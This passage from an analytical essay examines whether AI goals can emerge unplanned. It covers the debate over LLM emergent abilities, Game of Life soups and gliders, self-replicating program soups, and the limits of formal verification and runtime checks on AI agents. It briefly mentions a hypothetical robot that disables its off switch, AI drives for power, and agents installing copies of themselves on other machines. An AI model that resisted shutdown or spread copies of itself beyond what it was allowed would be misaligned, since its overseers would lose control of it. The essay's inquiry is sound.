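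However, running a system many times can support a general prediction. Bedau describes a variant called 3-3 Life, in which a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Every starting pattern quickly shrinks to at most a few small shapes that stay still or blink. People discovered this law by watching many patterns, not by deriving it from the rule, and can now rely on it for patterns they have not run. A prediction that AI systems will develop a certain goal could have similar support, but it would have to come from observing systems or from an argument about how they work, because calling the goal emergent provides none.

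### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This notion differs from Bedau's because it compares models of different sizes rather than a whole with its parts. The paper collects dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. For example, Krakauer and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

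One of Wei and colleagues' examples shows that a model's failure can be a poor guide to what larger models can do. Even at its largest size, OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural change GPT-3's developers had proposed. Wei and colleagues also stressed that developers had not explicitly included such tasks in training.

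Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps mostly come from how researchers keep score. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors are independent, then

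accuracy ≈ pᴸ

Schaeffer and colleagues grant that errors are not really independent, but the formula matches the published curves well. Take a ten-digit answer with one token per digit, and six imaginary models, each larger than the last:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
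| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The models' accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but someone who looked only at the last column would see almost no success and then a sudden jump. A small test exaggerates the jump. With 100 questions, each of the two weakest models would more likely than not score zero and seem to lack the ability entirely.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Under multiple-choice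 grading, a model that raises the right answer's probability from 49% to 51% on a two-way question goes from no credit to full credit.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could hide gradual progress, but they doubted that this was the whole explanation. Later work gives that doubt some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two broad knowledge tests the turning point remained even under continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer. Counting wrong tokens also has problems. If the right answer is 8,412, a model that answers 1,412 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task this measure did not track exact match closely and barely distinguished easy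 questions from hard ones.

The best evidence for real jumps comes from watching individual models learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size from different random starting parameters. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because the probability itself jumped. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

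The timing of these jumps varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a related effect among models trained on addition. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled longer sums well and a group that handled them badly. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on chance. Scoring methods probably produced many of the published jumps, but models also seem to acquire some skills abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues used small models and simple tasks, so their experiments don't show how many of the abilities on the original list are acquired this way.

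Krakauer and colleagues think the word "emergent" requires evidence that a network has formed new internal variables that summarise many small details and are sufficient to explain or predict its behaviour, so even a real jump would not be enough to justify it. A possible example is OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, but Krakauer and colleagues caution that this may be a large collection of rules of thumb, and that there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. They also don't accept "nobody trained it to do this" as sufficient, because the training text may have implicitly programmed the ability.

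This standard differs from Bedau's, which concerns whether there is a shortcut from the detailed rules to the result. A system can meet both. In 3-3 Life, for example, finding the exact final pattern takes a simulation, but a simple law describes what all the final patterns have in common. Krakauer and colleagues' standard is more useful for thinking about goals, because applying it means looking inside a system for something that explains its behaviour across many situations.

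### Abilities and goals

An ability is something a system can do, and a goal is something it tries to bring about. A model that goes from 8% to 80% on addition has become much better at giving sums when asked. The test supplies the task, so the score would be the same whether or not the model tended to pursue anything of its own. The same ability can also serve opposite goals. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help repair the software or attack it.

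New abilities can still make a system more dangerous. The coffee robot cannot disable its off switch on purpose until it can work out what the switch does, so a sudden gain in ability could let a system act on a goal it already has. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the worry that larger models might acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. That is a good reason to test for such capabilities, but it is not evidence that a system has such a goal.

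Arguments from emergence often begin with skills such as arithmetic. We can see why training would produce these skills, since a model that can add will be better at predicting the next digit in text that contains sums. The claim that training would also produce a drive for power needs a separate argument. Researchers have also reported "emergent misalignment" and "emergent values", which concern models' behavior and preferences. Those findings may be evidence about goals, but a sudden improvement on an arithmetic test does not make them more likely to be correct.

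## What appears unplanned in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is useful for studying how much structure arises without planning. It has only a few rules, and volunteers have run it from more than 587 trillion random starting patterns and counted what was left. Enthusiasts have also spent over fifty years deliberately building patterns in it, so we can compare what arises by itself with what people had to make.

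### The rules and the glider

The mathematician John Conway invented the game at Cambridge. The grid is endless, and a cell's eight neighbours are the cells that touch its sides or corners. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Every other cell is dead at the next step. All the cells change at once, so a birth cannot affect its neighbours until the next step.

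According to Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, Conway chose these numbers after experimenting for a long time to find rules that would make the behaviour "both interesting and unpredictable". He wanted some patterns to look as if they would grow for ever, without there being a simple proof that any of them did. So he planned for the game to be lively, but did not plan any particular pattern. Under Bedau's Spreading Life, by contrast, a random start would just become a growing mass of living cells.

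There is nothing in the rules about movement, since a cell can only live or die where it is. Yet some patterns travel. The smallest is the glider, which has five living cells. Here it is over four steps, with # for a living cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
     start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
    A B C D    A B C D    A B C D    A B C D    A B C D
1   . # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
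2   . . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
3   # # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
4   . . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, B1 has only one living neighbour, C2, so it dies. A3 also has only one, B3, and dies too. C2, B3 and C3 each have two or three, so they survive. The dead cells A2 and B4 each have exactly three, so they come alive. B2, in the middle, has five living neighbours and stays dead. The same counting gives the other steps (the numbers in brackets are living neighbours):

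| Step | Cells that die | Cells that survive | Cells that come alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 (1), A3 (1) | C2 (3), B3 (3), C3 (2) | A2, B4 |
| 2 | A2 (1), B3 (4) | C2 (2), C3 (3), B4 (2) | A3, C4 |
| 3 | C2 (1), A3 (1) | C3 (3), B4 (3), C4 (2) | B2, D3 |
| 4 | B2 (1), C3 (4) | D3 (2), B4 (2), C4 (3) | C2, D4 |

After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further right and one further down. No cell has moved, and all five of the original living cells have died along the way, although C2 has come alive again. If nothing gets in its way, the glider will be 100 cells away diagonally after 400 steps.

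Nobody designed the glider. According to *Glider*, a page on the enthusiasts' reference site LifeWiki, Conway's group was following the R pentomino by hand in the autumn of 1969. Richard Guy was keeping track of the debris, and at step 69 he noticed a piece that was "walking". The rules also imply a speed limit that nobody wrote into them. Conway proved that no pattern can travel diagonally through empty space faster than the glider.

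### A census of random patterns

Adam P. Goucher started Catagolue, an online census of what random patterns turn into, in February 2015. It works much like an experiment on spontaneous emergence. A volunteer's computer fills a 16-by-16 square at random, giving each cell an even chance of being alive, and leaves the rest of the grid empty. Enthusiasts call such a pattern a soup. The program runs the soup until it settles, separates the objects that remain and adds them to a running count. As far as anyone knows, what a soup leaves behind is usually weakly emergent, so the program has to simulate each step to find it. According to *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023), a standard computer can process tens of thousands of soups per second.

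The experiment would be worthless if volunteers could submit soups they had designed to produce something special. The program therefore generates each soup from a string of text with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Nobody knows how to find a string that produces a chosen soup except by trial and error. The same string always produces the same soup, so other people can repeat any run. Catagolue's *About* lists both advantages. Volunteers also check one another's results before the results enter the census.

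By 2 June 2026 the volunteers had run at least 587,443,221,069,880 soups, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet*. These had left more than 7.3 quadrillion objects of 553,848 types. In March 2025, Catagolue (2025) listed about 319 trillion soups and 542,283 types, so 84% more soups had added only about 2% more types. Part of this slowdown may be because some volunteers now search with graphics processors, which give each soup a quick first run and examine it fully only if something unusual happens.

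Even this many soups is a tiny sample, because a square of 256 cells has 2²⁵⁶ possible fillings, or about 10⁷⁷. The census therefore gives good estimates for common objects but little information about anything that arises less than once in hundreds of trillions of soups.

### What turns up

Nearly every soup leaves blocks, blinkers and beehives. A block is a two-by-two square that never changes, a blinker is a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, and a beehive is an unchanging ring of six cells. According to LifeWiki's *Natural*, gliders appear in most soups. Figures in LifeWiki's *OCA:Pedestrian Life/List of common objects*, which compares Life with a slightly different rule, imply that blocks make up about 31% of all objects in the Life census, blinkers 29%, beehives 16% and gliders 9%. The glider, a moving object that nobody planned, is therefore among the most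 common objects in the game.

After the first few objects, the frequencies fall very steeply. Enthusiasts call any pattern that travels and returns to its original shape a spaceship. LifeWiki's *List of natural spaceships* gives these shares of all the spaceships in the census as of October 2022:

| Spaceship | Fewest living cells | Share of all spaceships |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | 5 | 99.8% |
| Lightweight spaceship | 9 | 1 in 686 |
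| Middleweight spaceship | 11 | 1 in 2,603 |
| Heavyweight spaceship | 13 | 1 in 14,979 |
| Commonest pair of middleweight spaceships | 20 | 1 in 5.3 billion |
| Coe ship | 28 | 1 in 3.6 trillion |
| Loafer | 20 | fewer than 1 in 200 trillion |

Small patterns tend to be more common, but size does not reliably predict frequency. The loafer is no bigger than the pair of middleweight spaceships, yet it is at least 37,000 times rarer. People had known of the loafer since 2013, but no random soup produced one until 2020.

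The census also contains many oscillators, which repeat without moving. Blinkers make up 99% of them. LifeWiki's *List of common oscillators* also includes the queen bee shuttle, in which a small active shape runs back and forth between two blocks every 30 steps. Its two forms together accounted for only about one oscillator in 160 million in 2022, but the census is so large that it contains a great many queen bee shuttles.

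Some soups never stop growing. A switch engine is an untidy pattern that travels diagonally and leaves debris behind it. On its own it eventually breaks down, but a block in the right place can keep it going for ever. One stabilised kind leaves eight new blocks every 288 steps. LifeWiki's *Block-laying switch engine* ranks it as the 64th most common object in the census, with a frequency rating equivalent to about one for every 230,000 gliders. The other leaves various still objects and a glider every 384 steps, according to LifeWiki's *Glider-producing switch engine/Snippet*.

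Conway originally conjectured that no pattern could grow without limit, and he offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this before the end of 1970. He was wrong about what the rules allowed, and unlimited growth happens quite often without any planning. At the speeds that Brown and colleagues give, a modern computer running random soups would typically find a counterexample within a few minutes.

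### What has not turned up

According to LifeWiki's *Did you know*, switch engines, alone or in pairs, are the only patterns with unbounded growth that anyone has seen emerge from an ordinary soup. As of March 2025, no such soup had produced a Gosper glider gun, a 36-cell pattern that stays in one place and fires a glider every 30 steps forever. LifeWiki's *Gosper glider gun* lists no later case.

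The gun probably appears in fewer than one soup in 100 trillion. If the rate were that high, the chance of seeing none in 319 trillion soups would be e^(−3.19), or about 4%.

The gun consists of two queen bee shuttles and two blocks, all of which appear in soups. To form the gun, these parts must also be the right distance apart and at the right points in their cycles. Soups have come close to producing it. Catagolue's *Berger's p30* describes an oscillator made of two queen bee shuttles that clear away each other's debris, and this oscillator had appeared in soups twice by May 2020.

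One partial exception came on 9 November 2022, when Open Science Grid, a network that provides computing power to the census, found a fourfold variant of the gun in a *symmetric* soup. The program makes one kind of symmetric soup by joining a random square to a rotated copy of itself. The rules treat all directions alike, so a pattern cannot lose its symmetry as it develops. If a queen bee forms in one part, another forms at the same moment in each matching part. An exact arrangement of several objects therefore needs far fewer coincidences than it would in an ordinary soup.

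LifeWiki calls an object *natural* if it has come out of an ordinary soup at least once and *semi-natural* if it has come only out of symmetric ones. "Semi-natural" seems a fair label for the 2022 find, because nobody was trying to produce a gun, but someone had given the starting pattern a symmetry that would almost never arise by chance.

The gun might still arise from an ordinary soup. In 2020 Oscar Cunningham used a search program to find a 16 by 16 starting pattern that develops into a two-engine Cordership, a spaceship that people had built from switch engines. According to LifeWiki, random sampling had not settled this case. Whether a pattern counts as "natural" therefore depends partly on how many soups people have run.

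If every cell of an endless grid started alive or dead at random, each finite pattern would appear somewhere, including guns and even computers. But the chance that any given rectangle of 36 by 9 cells starts as a gun is 1 in 2³²⁴, or about 3 in 10⁹⁸. Patterns can also develop from simpler debris, which should make them less rare than this. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* describes how Nick Gotts studied the growth of complexity from random starts in the 1990s. One of his early results was that 53 gliders, arriving one after another from the same direction, can build a block-laying switch engine.

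Some patterns, however, can never develop from another pattern, so they can exist only at the start. Enthusiasts call these Gardens of Eden, and people have found some with as few as 45 living cells. Because the rules prevent these patterns from developing, a larger census would not find them.

### Guns, circuits and computers

Bill Gosper refuted Conway's conjecture in November 1970 with a gun he made by arranging queen bees, small shapes that had turned up unplanned. The R pentomino produces one at step 774. After 15 steps, a queen bee has turned round and left a beehive behind it. After 15 more, it has turned round again and left a second beehive, and it then crashes into the first.

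Gosper saw that he could place queen bees so that their beehives destroyed one another. Richard Howell then noticed that a well-placed block would destroy a beehive and survive, which led to the queen bee shuttle. When Gosper put two shuttles together, their collisions produced a glider every 30 steps. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, Wolfram calls the result the first major example of a structure found at least partly by construction.

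Gliders can also carry information. A glider at an expected place in a stream can stand for 1, and a gap for 0. If such a stream, A, crosses the steady stream from a gun, timed so that gliders that meet destroy each other, a glider from the gun gets through only where A has a gap, so the surviving stream is NOT A. If NOT A then crosses a second stream, B, a glider from B survives only where NOT A has a gap, which is where A has a glider, so what is left of B is A AND B. With enough of these two operations, and ways to copy and turn streams, one can build any logic circuit.

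According to LifeWiki's *Timeline of Life facts*, Conway published a proof in 1982 that Life can support a universal computer. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough room and time. Enthusiasts later built many kinds of working machines in Life. Wolfram describes a pattern that emits a lightweight spaceship at step 100 + 120n only if n is a prime number. It emits one at step 940 (n = 7), but none at steps 1,060 and 1,180 (n = 8 and 9). In 2016 someone completed a programmable 8-bit computer made only of glider guns, glider duplicators and a device for turning gliders.

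No soup has produced anything like these circuits. A person chose what each one should compute, then placed its parts and timed its signals to carry out that computation.

### Patterns that copy themselves

Gardner traces the idea of a self-copying pattern to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s wanted to prove that machines could reproduce. Von Neumann used a grid whose cells had 29 possible states, and showed that a pattern of about 200,000 cells could build a copy of itself from a blueprint. Conway's 1982 proof also covered a universal constructor in Life, a machine that builds other patterns from instructions. No one built a complete self-constructing pattern until 2010, when Andrew Wade made Gemini, a spaceship that travels by building a new copy of itself and removing the old one.

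One measure of how much design such a pattern requires is the number of gliders that must collide to make it. A lightweight spaceship can be made from three and Gosper's gun from eight, but the best direct recipe for Gemini uses 173,449. Another technique uses only 15 gliders to make any pattern that gliders can build, however large. This does not make the design simpler, because the distances between the 15 gliders encode the instructions for building the pattern.

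Gemini leaves only one copy of itself at a time. In 2018 Goucher completed the 0E0P metacell, a pattern of over 18 million cells that acts as a single giant cell. It can build copies of itself in the empty space around it, and was the first pattern in Life whose copies could multiply and spread across the grid. Enthusiasts had known since the early 1970s that such replicators must exist. As of 2025, nobody had found a finite elementary replicator in Life, meaning one that is not an assembly of engineered machinery.

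Copying does not always require complicated machinery, though. Around 1960 Edward Fredkin devised a rule under which a cell is alive at the next step if an odd number of its four side neighbours are alive now. A single living cell becomes four after one step, and any finite pattern, even a random one, eventually becomes four copies of itself, then sixteen, and so on. Whether replicators appear without design therefore depends heavily on the rules.

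### Design, search and chance

Unplanned structure is common in Life, but the structures most like machines have so far come from design or directed search. The boundary between the two groups is not sharp. The glider-producing switch engine turns up in soups and, like Gosper's gun, makes gliders forever. But it travels and leaves debris, whereas the gun stays put and sends out a clean, regular stream, which is why circuit builders need the gun.

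Builders also depend on parts they did not plan. Gliders, blocks and queen bees were all found before anyone had a use for them. But a part's usefulness has little to do with how often it appears. Wolfram found that the most common part in recorded constructions is the eater, a still pattern that can destroy a glider and repair itself, and that it is quite rare in random soups. Johnston and Greene (2022) note in *Conway's Game of Life* that most recent discoveries build on earlier patterns and techniques. Soups cannot accumulate parts in this way because each one starts afresh.

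Much of what people credit to design comes from search. In 1989 Dean Hickerson wrote a program that looked for oscillators by filling in a small grid cell by cell, for every step of the cycle. It abandoned a partial pattern as soon as a cell broke the rules or failed to repeat on time. Wolfram analysed descriptions of recently recorded structures and concluded that search had become the main way of finding new ones.

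People often combine the two methods. In 2017 a search turned up a pattern that almost moved like a chess knight but then fell apart. The next year another search found a tail that fixed it, producing the spaceship Sir Robin. In a discussion of nooks's post, *1D Conway's Life glider found, 3.7B cells long*, Cunningham explained that enthusiasts find small patterns by search or from soups and then combine them into larger ones.

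A search can find patterns that its programmer could not have imagined, and perhaps nobody can explain why they work. In that respect, its results are as unplanned as those of a soup. But someone chose what Hickerson's program searched for, and the program discarded every candidate that failed the test. No such test selects the blocks and gliders that a soup settles into.

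## What the Game of Life shows about other programs

Gliders provide a short argument against the inference from absence:

1. Life's rules cover only the birth, survival and death of single cells, and there is nothing in them about gliders.
2. Gliders appear in most random soups.
3. So a program can produce things that its rules do not mention.
4. So we cannot conclude that a program will not produce something merely because its rules do not mention it.

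The R pentomino produces a glider even though it contains none at the start. Nobody chooses the contents of a soup, so even a glider that was there from the first step would be one that nobody wrote.

This refutes the inference from absence as a general claim about every program and every behaviour. Most things that aren't written into a program's rules never happen, so a defender could fall back on a claim about probability. Nearly all possible 300-cell patterns, for example, will never appear in any soup that people run. But neither gliders nor Gosper's glider gun is written into the rules, and gliders are common in soups, while no ordinary soup is known to have produced the gun. Someone who knew only that both were absent from the rules would have no reason to expect gliders rather than guns, so that absence can't explain why the gun is so rare.

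Goals may be different from gliders, but a defender who relies on that difference needs a reason why goals in particular must be written in. The coffee robot's interest in its off switch, which nobody wrote in, is already evidence that they don't have to be.

### From gliders to goals

The argument so far tells us only what we cannot rule out. To reach the conclusion that an AI system will develop goals of its own, we would need at least three more premises:

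5. Goals can arise without anyone writing them, as gliders do.
6. If something can arise in a program, it probably will.
7. AI systems resemble random soups in the ways that matter.

Goals can plausibly arise without being explicitly programmed, but the evidence for this comes from cases like the coffee robot. The glider adds little evidence, because a shape that moves may not have a goal at all.

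The gun's rarity shows that it is a mistake to conclude that something will probably happen because it can. An AI system could conceivably acquire a drive to stay switched on or a drive to be switched off, so the same reasoning would make both drives probable, and they cannot both be.

The comparison with soups fails because Life has no objective and no procedure that selects some patterns over others. Training does select, and this greatly affects what arises. Suppose a program has to find one particular filling of the 324 cells that a glider gun occupies. Drawing complete fillings at random would take about 2³²⁴ attempts, but changing one cell at a time, with feedback after each change on whether the filling is closer, would take at most 324. Training gives a network similar step-by-step feedback, but it leads towards low error rather than a design that someone has in mind.

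A trained network also gets much of its structure from its data, whereas a soup has only its random starting pattern. So how often an object appears in soups is a poor guide to what training will produce. We can't infer whether a network will develop a drive for power from the fact that gliders are common and guns are rare.

### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

But selection can begin without a programmed objective. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues studied soups of short computer programs instead of cells. A typical soup held 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The researchers ran them in BFF, an extension of the deliberately minimal programming language Brainfuck. BFF has only ten instructions, which can move two pointers, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a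 loop. Most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing when run.

In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random. It joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes, ran the string as a single program, and cut it in half again. A program's instructions and its data are the same bytes, so running a pair could rewrite both halves. The computer also changed a few bytes at random. It never scored or rewarded the programs, and it never added or removed any.

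In about 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners came to dominate the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one. To check whether the takeovers were due to a lucky start, they stopped the runs after 128 epochs and found a takeover in only 3 of 1,000. When they planted a single hand-written replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, so most of the replicators that arose on their own must have formed later. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off the random changes, so they concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

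Two of the same researchers have since helped to revise that conclusion. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a test that recognises a replicator directly, by running a program against random partners for several generations. In the variant they mainly studied, a soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but giving each byte an even chance of being an instruction cut this to 450,000, and one further adjustment reduced it to 94,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but replicators need it to spread, because they need other programs to overwrite. The result fits with older work by Koza, who found self-replicating programs in Lisp by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

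The programming language also strongly affects whether replicators arise. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They never saw one arise, even after billions of executions, although replicators spread readily once planted. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal, but that other factors do too.

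Unlike Life's gliders, these experiments show that once a replicator exists, programs that copy themselves well become more common than programs that don't, even though nobody set copying as an objective. In a soup of programs for the Z80, a real processor, replicators with more efficient copying instructions usually replaced the early ones. This provides the kind of further reason that the inference from emergence needs, but only for self-copying, and only where programs can overwrite one another and short replicators exist. Ordinary training does not meet these conditions, because the training procedure writes the network's parameters and the network does not copy itself over its rivals. AI agents that could install copies of themselves on other computers would match the conditions more closely.

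### What the rules can tell us in advance

Anyone can work out that a glider will travel by applying the rules for four steps. But because Life can run any computation, no general method can determine, for every starting pattern and object, whether the pattern will ever produce the object.

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If some program H could, then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

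Now suppose that a method M could always determine whether a Life pattern will produce a given object. We could then find out whether any program p stops:

1. Build a computer in Life that runs p and uses only gliders as signals.
2. Add a device that makes three gliders collide to form a lightweight spaceship when p stops. Arrange the machine so that no such spaceship forms otherwise.
3. Use M to determine whether the whole pattern will ever produce a lightweight spaceship.

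M would solve the halting problem, so M cannot exist either. If we run the pattern and the spaceship appears, we have our answer, but if it has not appeared after a trillion steps, it may still appear later.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. A program computes a function f, which gives its output for each input on which it stops. *Rice's theorem* (1953) states that if a property depends only on f, and some programs have it while others lack it, no method can determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, no method can determine for every program whether some input will make it print a threat. Checking whether the program's text contains the word "threat" is easy, because that is a property of the text and not of f. The inference from absence uses a fact about the text to draw a conclusion about behaviour.

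Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but we can still know a great deal about particular ones. For example, a program that prints 0 whatever its input will never print a threat. Both results also assume unlimited memory. A Life grid of 20 by 20 cells has only 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and running it until then would reveal everything it will ever do. Real computers also have limited memory, so the same method would work on them in principle, but it could take far too many steps. Even the 20 by 20 grid has about 10¹²⁰ possible states.

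### Ruling things out by proof

Some things can never happen in Life, and people have proved it from the rules. Conway's speed limit for diagonal travel has a short proof. Take a three-by-three part of the grid and number its diagonal lines:

```
    A B C
1   - - 0
2   - 0 1
3   0 1 2
```

Suppose every living cell on the grid is on line 0 or behind it, towards the top left. Could C3, on line 2, be alive two steps later?

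After one step, no cell on line 2 can be alive, because each has only one neighbour on or behind line 0. So C3 would have to be born at the second step, which requires B2, B3 and C2 all to be alive after the first. B3 can be born at the first step only if A2, A3 and B2 are alive at the start, because these are its only neighbours on or behind line 0. Likewise, C2 can be born only if B1, B2 and C1 are alive at the start. But then B2 starts with at least four living neighbours, A2, A3, B1 and C1, so it dies at the first step. Since C3's birth requires B2 to be alive after that step, C3 cannot be alive after two steps.

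A pattern can therefore advance through empty space by at most one line every two steps. Moving one cell diagonally means crossing two lines, so it takes at least four steps, which is how long the glider takes. Applying the argument to both diagonals shows that no pattern can travel horizontally or vertically faster than one cell every two steps.

One can also prove that Gardens of Eden exist without finding one. Take a five-by-five block in which only the central cell is alive. That cell dies at once and has no effect on any other cell, so the block leads to the same result as an empty block. Of the 2²⁵ ways to fill a block, at least two are therefore interchangeable. Now divide a huge square into n × n such blocks. Its contents can lead to at most (2²⁵ − 1)^(n²) different results in its interior, meaning everything except the outermost ring of cells. But there are 2^((5n − 2)²) ways to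 fill that interior. When n is greater than about 465 million,

(2²⁵ − 1)^(n²) < 2^((5n − 2)²)

so there are more patterns than results, and at least one pattern cannot develop from any other.

Life's rules contain nothing about speed limits, Gardens of Eden or gliders. So we can sometimes rule out an unplanned behaviour, but we have to prove that the rules prevent it, and the fact that nobody wrote it in doesn't prove that.

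The same is true of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. It turned these tests into mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

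Claude also found bugs that testers had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes. Nobody meant to write these bugs, and a programmer looking for an instruction to crash would not have found one. The proofs cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions that each one states, and they apply only to single-threaded programs on one type of processor in a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

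There is no comparable proof that a large neural network lacks a particular goal. As *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains, any such proof depends on a precise property, a model, a set of assumptions, and a match between the model and the system people use. Each of these is a problem for a proof about a network's goals.

The property is probably the hardest to supply. "The program never writes outside this block of memory" has an exact meaning, but nobody has agreed on a formal definition of "the system does not seek power". Even for ordinary software, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone must first specify how the program should behave. Tests of Claude on logic bugs show how much the specification matters. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these as bugs in which software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it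 should work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude's informal correctness proofs uncovered 8 of 21 known bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule.

Automatically translating ordinary language into formal statements does not yet solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that the translations usually have the correct form but often the wrong meaning. A valid proof based on such a translation may therefore still give false assurance.

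Even with a good definition, the network would be hard to reason about. A prover can establish something about each function and loop in a library and combine the results, but a network's billions of parameters don't divide as easily into such parts. Checking every input is also infeasible, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. An agent might also pursue a goal over weeks of dealing with people and other software, so the proof would need a model of them as well.

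Engineers can more easily prove things about the code around a network than about the network itself. For example, they could prove that a payment program refuses every transfer above $100, whatever the network outputs. This would rule out larger transfers without establishing what the network's goals are. Checking actions as they happen is the only approach in the survey with demonstrated use in real products, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make agents complete their tasks safely.

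### Could a small region steer a large one?

In 2021, Alex Flint, an independent researcher, used Life to ask about control. He imagined a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells in which someone chooses the contents of one corner, 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells, or 1/10²⁰ of the area. The other cells start in random states, which the person can't see before choosing. Flint asked whether the person could fill the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

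Flint thought one way to do it might be to build an AI in the corner. The AI would need a program to decide what to do next, and some means of sensing its surroundings, acting on them and spreading across the grid. He then proposed the "AI hypothesis", that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so by perceiving, thinking and acting in a recognisably AI-like way. He counted only patterns that could arrange the region into any simple shape, to exclude things like exploding stars, which also affect huge regions.

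In Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* the Dominican friar Robert Verrill accepts that Life can do whatever an ordinary computer can, and he concludes that neither could have cognitive states. He argues that a single cell can distinguish only three kinds of surroundings, and that once we know the state of every cell, we don't need to suppose that larger systems exist. By that reasoning, we don't need to suppose that gliders exist either, but thinking in terms of gliders lets us predict where one will be in 400 steps without tracking individual cells. Even if Verrill is right about cognitive states, Flint's question is what the grid will look like, and the answer does not depend on whether anything in it thinks.

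Replies to Flint pointed out that if the opposite corner happened to contain the same pattern turned upside down and the rest of the grid were empty, the whole grid would stay symmetrical for ever and could never become a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore amended the question to require success for only 99% of random starts. A rival AI is very unlikely to form by chance. In a random grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, we should expect to find a particular pattern somewhere only if it has fewer than about 199 cells, since 2¹⁹⁹ is roughly 10⁶⁰. The largest such square is about 14 by 14 cells, which is far too small to hold a computer.

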